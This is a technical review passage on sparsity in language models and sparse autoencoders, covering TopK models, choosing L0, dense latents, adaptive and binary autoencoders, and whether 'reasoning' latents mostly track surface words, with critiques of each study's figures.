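### Language models with a fixed number of active coordinates

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, enforced sparsity more directly. In all but the last two layers of a transformer, they kept the 64 largest coordinates of each token's hidden state and set the rest to zero. With 2,048 coordinates, only about 3 per cent can be active. They phased this rule in over the first fifth of training. It gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because its effect depends on the choice of axes.

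The table compares their models with 24 layers. Lower perplexity is better, and the other columns give accuracy on three tests.

| Model | Perplexity | LAMBADA | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1,024 coordinates | 11.76 | 31.6% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| TopK, 1,024 coordinates | 14.96 | 33.3% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Ordinary, 2,048 coordinates | 9.33 | 38.8% | 64.1% | 37.5% |
| TopK, 2,048 coordinates | 11.63 | 35.1% | 32.6% | 27.9% |

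The wider TopK model predicts text only about as well as an ordinary model half as wide, although Takahashi and colleagues call the results competitive. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is barely half that of the ordinary model of the same width. The accuracy figures may be unreliable, because the paper's tables for other settings list identical rows of accuracies for models with different perplexities.

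Sparsity itself may not cause most of the increase in perplexity. In a smaller model with 1,024 coordinates and eight layers, perplexity was 14.67 without the rule, 15.81 when half the coordinates stayed active, and 16.13 when only 64 did. Most of the increase therefore appeared under the mildest version of the rule. The new activation function might be responsible, for example if it removes negative values from the residual stream.

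Takahashi and colleagues used two entropies to measure how specialised each neuron (a coordinate of the hidden state) was. One of these, token entropy, is computed from the share of a neuron's total activation that falls on each vocabulary item. A neuron that responds only to "work" would score 0. In ordinary models, the average was 9.3 to 9.5 in early layers and 8 to 9 near the output. In TopK layers it was 6 to 7, equivalent to each neuron's activation being spread evenly over roughly 400 to 1,100 vocabulary items.

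A code without meaningful categories could score equally low. The vocabulary has 32,000 items, and in the wider model one neuron in 32 is active on each token. If each neuron responded equally to a random 1,000 items, or one in 32, and all items were equally common, its entropy would be $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. The low scores therefore show that neurons respond to fewer vocabulary items, but not that those items are related. Token entropy also requires non-negative activations, and an ordinary residual stream contains many negative values, so the scores for the ordinary models depend on an additional rule for handling them.

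Semantic entropy is meant to take meaning into account. For each neuron, Takahashi and colleagues selected the vocabulary items that activated it most and computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair. They sorted the similarities into 1,000 bins, gave pairs of common items more weight, and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy was 4.3 to 4.4 bits in ordinary models and 3.0 to 3.7 bits in TopK models.

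However, this score measures whether the similarities are equal, not whether they are high. If three unrelated words all have pairwise similarities of 0.02, the similarities fall into one bin and the score is 0. If three related words have similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the similarities fall into separate bins and the score is 1.58 bits, assuming the pairs have equal weight. The score also tends to be lower when a neuron has fewer selected items, because there are fewer pairs to spread over the bins. Comparing the average similarity with that of random sets of the same size and word frequency would be a better way to measure shared meaning.

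Takahashi and colleagues also chose neurons with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand and added a constant to one neuron's activation at every token. The effects on the generated text are better evidence that some neurons have a meaning of their own. After the prompt "Once upon a time", increasing a "number" neuron produced a stream of number words, and increasing a "science" neuron produced a story about scientists. Increasing a "work" neuron produced a repetitive passage about engines and a power plant. Early in training, that neuron responded to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers.

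These neurons influence the output roughly as their labels suggest, although the paper shows only a few examples. To show that sparsity made them more interpretable, the experiment would also need neurons from an ordinary model, chosen and changed in the same way.

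## Sparsity of learned features in sparse autoencoders

TopK language models limit the number of active coordinates in the model itself, whereas an SAE limits activity only among its own latents and leaves the language model unchanged. When training an SAE, the researcher largely determines how many latents will be active, so that number is not a reliable count of the features on a token.

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. Density is the share of tokens on which a particular latent is active. The average L0 equals the sum of all the latents' densities, so an SAE with 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 80 has an average density of 0.49 per cent. Individual densities can differ greatly from this average. A latent that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 100 latents that are each active on 0.5 per cent.

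### How training sets L0

For each token, an SAE's encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent, and a rule then determines which latents are active. Under an L1 penalty, if the latents' directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the best activation for a latent with pre-activation $a$ is the $z \ge 0$ that minimises $(z-a)^2 + \lambda z$. The solution is $z = \max(a - \lambda/2,\, 0)$, so the latent is inactive whenever $a$ is $\lambda/2$ or less.

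A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest latent activations for each token. BatchTopK keeps the $bK$ largest in a batch of $b$ tokens, so the number can vary between tokens while the average stays at $K$. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. It is trained with a penalty for activating too many latents, and the researcher chooses the penalty's strength.

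The table applies three of these rules to a token on which four latents have readings of 4, 2, 2 and 1.

| Rule | Setting | Activations | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | λ = 2 | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| L1 penalty | λ = 4 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| TopK | K = 3 | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 3 |
| TopK | K = 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| JumpReLU | threshold 1.5 | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 3 |
| JumpReLU | threshold 3 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

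Any of the rules can produce an L0 of 3 or 1 from the same readings, so an L0 of 80 does not by itself mean that the language model represents 80 features on a typical token. L0 can still be useful for comparing inputs with one SAE whose rule lets the number of active features vary, as in the experiments with misspelled text.

### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE trained with a different one learns the wrong features. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a free choice between a sparser description (lower L0) and a more accurate reconstruction (higher L0).

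They tested this on artificial activation vectors built from features with known, perpendicular directions. In the smallest test, each of five features was present 40 per cent of the time, so an average of two were present at once. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of feature 0. If feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, these latents gained a negative component of it instead.

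A simple case shows why mixing features reduces the error. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the SAE can use only one latent per token. If both features are present at strength 1 and the SAE uses the latent for B, it misses A, and the squared error is 1. Tilting that latent's direction 10 degrees towards A cuts the error to 0.66. When B occurs alone, the tilt raises the error only from 0 to 0.03. The decoder's bias can supply an average amount of each missing feature, which probably explains why latents pick up only correlated features, and why they contain a negative component of a feature when the correlation is negative.

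Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it. They also trained SAEs on 50 features, of which they say 11 were present on average (the probabilities they list sum to 9.9, so one of these figures must be slightly off). With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. An SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly judge SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would rank the correct dictionary below the trained one.

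The L0 at which training starts also affects which features an SAE learns. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 still had many wrong features after reaching 11.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should be more alike. For a dictionary of $D$ latents with directions $d_i$, they compute the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

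$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert .$$

In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest when L0 was 11. The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at an L0 near 200 on more than 100 classification tasks that used only a few latents at a time. Public SAEs often have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

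The agreement between the two tests is good evidence that a very low L0 harms an SAE, but weaker evidence that a typical token has 200 features. In Gemma's layer 5, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Related features in a language model may also have similar directions, in which case the dictionary with the lowest average similarity would not be the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the check mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values.

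There may be no single correct L0. In an SAE with an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, possibly because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

### Latents that are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens

Even when L0 is low, an SAE usually has some latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Some researchers regard these dense latents as artefacts of training and have added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counting a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

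In one experiment, researchers took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and removed that subspace from the activation vectors. A new SAE trained on what was left had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

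Dense latents therefore reflect something in the residual stream, but not necessarily a dense feature. Many sparse features that share a subspace could give the same result, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of such features. The control also matched only the number of latents. The dense latents' subspace probably held more of the energy, so deleting it changed the residual stream more.

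Most latents that were active on more than 30 per cent of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Such a pair represents one quantity but adds two to the number of latents in use over a dataset, and it usually adds no more than one to a token's L0.

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six kinds.

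| Kind | What the latents follow or do | Evidence in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation above 0.4 in magnitude |
| Context-binding | the current topic, which differs between texts | steering in the middle layers |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | 40% of dense latents in layer 25 |
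| Alphabet | promote or suppress next tokens with a given first letter | 20% of dense latents in layer 25 |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | separation score of about 0.8 in early layers |
| Principal-component | the direction in which activations vary most | one pair with a cosine similarity above 0.75 |

These kinds cover less than half of the dense latents. The alphabet group's 21 latents are about a fifth of the dense latents in layer 25, which implies a total of about 105. Each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they add at least ten to the average L0. Part of any L0 may therefore come from latents that track properties relevant to almost every token, such as sentence position or the next token's first letter.

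One pair of context-binding latents in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers increased one latent of a pair while the model continued a text, then used a second language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs where this worked best, the result was inconclusive in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. These latents may have a clear meaning within each text but none that holds across texts. If so, measuring their selectivity over a whole dataset would make them look meaningless.

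One pair of nullspace latents closely followed the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. Deleting the pair lowered that entropy, but by much less when the researchers held the scale of the normalisation fixed. This suggests that extra energy in directions that barely affect the prediction raises the root mean square, so normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector and the prediction becomes less certain. Confidence could therefore change how the last hidden state's energy is distributed, which is another reason to control for confidence when studying difficulty.

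### Does the number of active features vary?

A TopK SAE represents every token with the same number of active latents. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue that later tokens need more because they carry more context. They collected the activation vectors at a given position from many texts and estimated the set's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the vectors vary. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, this number rose steadily with position.

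Intrinsic dimension and matrix-based entropy describe a set of vectors, while L0 describes a single vector. Texts have had more chance to diverge by the five-hundredth token than by the second, so the set of vectors at later positions can be more varied even if each token has the same number of active features.

The activation vectors of up to 500 earlier tokens could account for as much as 80 per cent of the variance in a token's vector. Lubana and colleagues therefore built an SAE that splits each vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and requires only the new part to be sparse. On web text, this SAE explained 79 per cent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. L0 means something different in this design because it counts only the features that the current token adds.

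Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, let $K$ depend on the complexity of the text. A language model rated texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. A linear probe learned to predict the rating from the activation vector of the last token. In Pythia-70M, its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. An S-shaped function then converts the predicted complexity $c$ into the number of latents:

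$$K(c) = K_{\min} + \frac{K_{\max} - K_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(u - 0.5)}}, \qquad u = \frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} .$$

The constant $s$ sets how steep the function is. The stated limits are 20 and 320 latents, although the paper describes a text that received 394.

Yao and colleagues report that more complex texts activate more latents, but the formula guarantees this. Their better evidence is that AdaptiveK reconstructed activations more accurately than SAEs with a fixed $K$ at the same average sparsity. But lower error does not establish that the latents are correct, as the mixed dictionaries in *Sparse but Wrong* show. BatchTopK would provide a more direct test because it can also give some texts more latents than others, but does not use a measure of text complexity to do so. If its L0 also rose with complexity, the formula could not be the reason.

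### Sparse on every token, dense over the dataset

Limiting the number of active latents per token does not control each latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. An SAE that activates two of its four latents per token could activate the same two every time, giving densities of 1, 1, 0 and 0, or activate all four equally often, giving densities of 0.5 each.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, try to solve this by applying entropy to a minibatch, a group of 512 activation vectors that the autoencoder processes together during training. (Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features also pools latents over many samples, but only after training.) Each latent is either on or off. If $\bar h_i$ is the share of the minibatch for which latent $i$ is on, training adds two penalties to the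 reconstruction error:

$$\alpha_e \Big(-\sum_i \bar h_i \log_2 \bar h_i\Big) + \alpha_c \sum_{i \ne j} \lvert \mathrm{cov}(h_i, h_j) \rvert .$$

The second penalty discourages latents from varying together. If the latents are independent, the entropy of the whole code is the sum of the individual latents' entropies, which is much easier to compute.

The entropy penalty does not directly favour low densities. In the example with four latents, the penalty is 0 for the SAE with two constant and two dead latents, and 2 bits for the SAE that uses all four equally. A latent adds most to the penalty when it is on for about 37 per cent of the minibatch, so above that density the penalty pushes the density up. Only the reconstruction error prevents the latents from becoming constant, since a constant latent cannot distinguish one vector from another.

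The printed formula also appears to omit the entropy term for the times when an on-off latent is off. Without that term, a latent that is on half the time contributes 0.5 bits of entropy instead of 1. Cho and colleagues report that their estimates were accurate on artificial data with a known entropy, so their code may have used the full formula.

The next table compares their autoencoder with a TopK SAE on two layers of Llama 3.2 1B. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, then judged whether other tokens that activated the latent fit the explanation. The score is the share of those tokens that fit, averaged over the latents in use.

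| Layer | Autoencoder | Latents in use | Latents with a score above 0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | binary | 3,012 | 2,249 | 0.42 |
| 5 | TopK | 3,531 | 2,614 | 0.44 |
| 11 | binary | 5,464 | 3,882 | 0.36 |
| 11 | TopK | 3,417 | 2,540 | 0.44 |

Cho and colleagues say that their method finds the most interpretable features, but this is true in layer 11 and not in layer 5, and counting features that score above 0 is a very lenient test. They also report that the method avoids dense latents, but their measure of activity contributes to this result. They rank a latent's activity by how far it departs from its average. A latent that is on for 90 per cent of tokens departs from its average by 0.1 on those tokens and by 0.9 on the rest, so the measure treats it as most active on the tokens where it is off.

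They also used the entropy to follow information through the model. In ordinary text, it rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. But in prompts for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, it fell as they added worked examples. The researchers suggest the examples remove information the task does not need. Like intrinsic dimension, this entropy describes how much the vectors vary across many texts, so a fall does not mean that any single vector became sparser.

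### Latents that follow words instead of reasoning

A latent can be sparse by both measures and still represent something less interesting than its label suggests. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by finding latents that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. A latent that detects the word "wait" would easily pass this test, because words like "wait" and "so" are more common in such solutions.

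*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines the latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, usually 100 for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each latent, the researchers found the 30 vocabulary items with the highest average activation and calculated their share of the latent's total activation. In 14 combinations from two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, this share exceeded half for 30 to 78 per cent of the latents. The researchers also calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens.

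One weakness of the share is that a latent active on 30 or fewer different vocabulary items automatically scores 1, whatever those items have in common. The result also varied with the dataset. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, 30 per cent of the latents selected with mathematics problems depended heavily on a few tokens, compared with 73 per cent of those selected with general questions. The two datasets mostly selected different latents.

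Ma and colleagues therefore also tested the words directly by inserting a few of each latent's strongest tokens into ordinary 64-token texts. In the same 14 combinations, this noticeably raised the activation of 59 to 94 per cent of the latents, compared with only 43 to 56 per cent in two Gemma 2 models. These ranges include small effects, and the researchers counted the best of several ways of inserting the tokens, which makes a positive result more likely. Large effects occurred for 25 to 65 per cent of the latents in the 14 combinations.

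In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the inserted words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning text, so the words reproduced less of the difference for a typical latent than for the mean.

Another test covered latents that did not respond to inserted words. A language model guessed what each latent detected, then wrote ordinary texts that should activate it and reasoning texts that should not. All 196 latents tested in the main combinations failed. Many of them responded to phrases that introduce a plan or to formal academic wording. The test is demanding because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Applying it to latents with a well-established meaning would show how often good latents fail.

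Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose that reasoning text has a cue of strength 1 along one direction, while the reasoning itself has the same average energy spread randomly over 100 others. Each of those directions then has a typical strength of 0.1. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ subtracts 0.2 from the magnitude of every reading and sets those below 0.2 to zero. The cue keeps 64 per cent of its energy, and the reasoning keeps about 1 per cent. The argument depends on the assumption that reasoning is spread over many directions. If the reasoning lay along a single direction, the penalty would preserve it as well as it preserves the cue.
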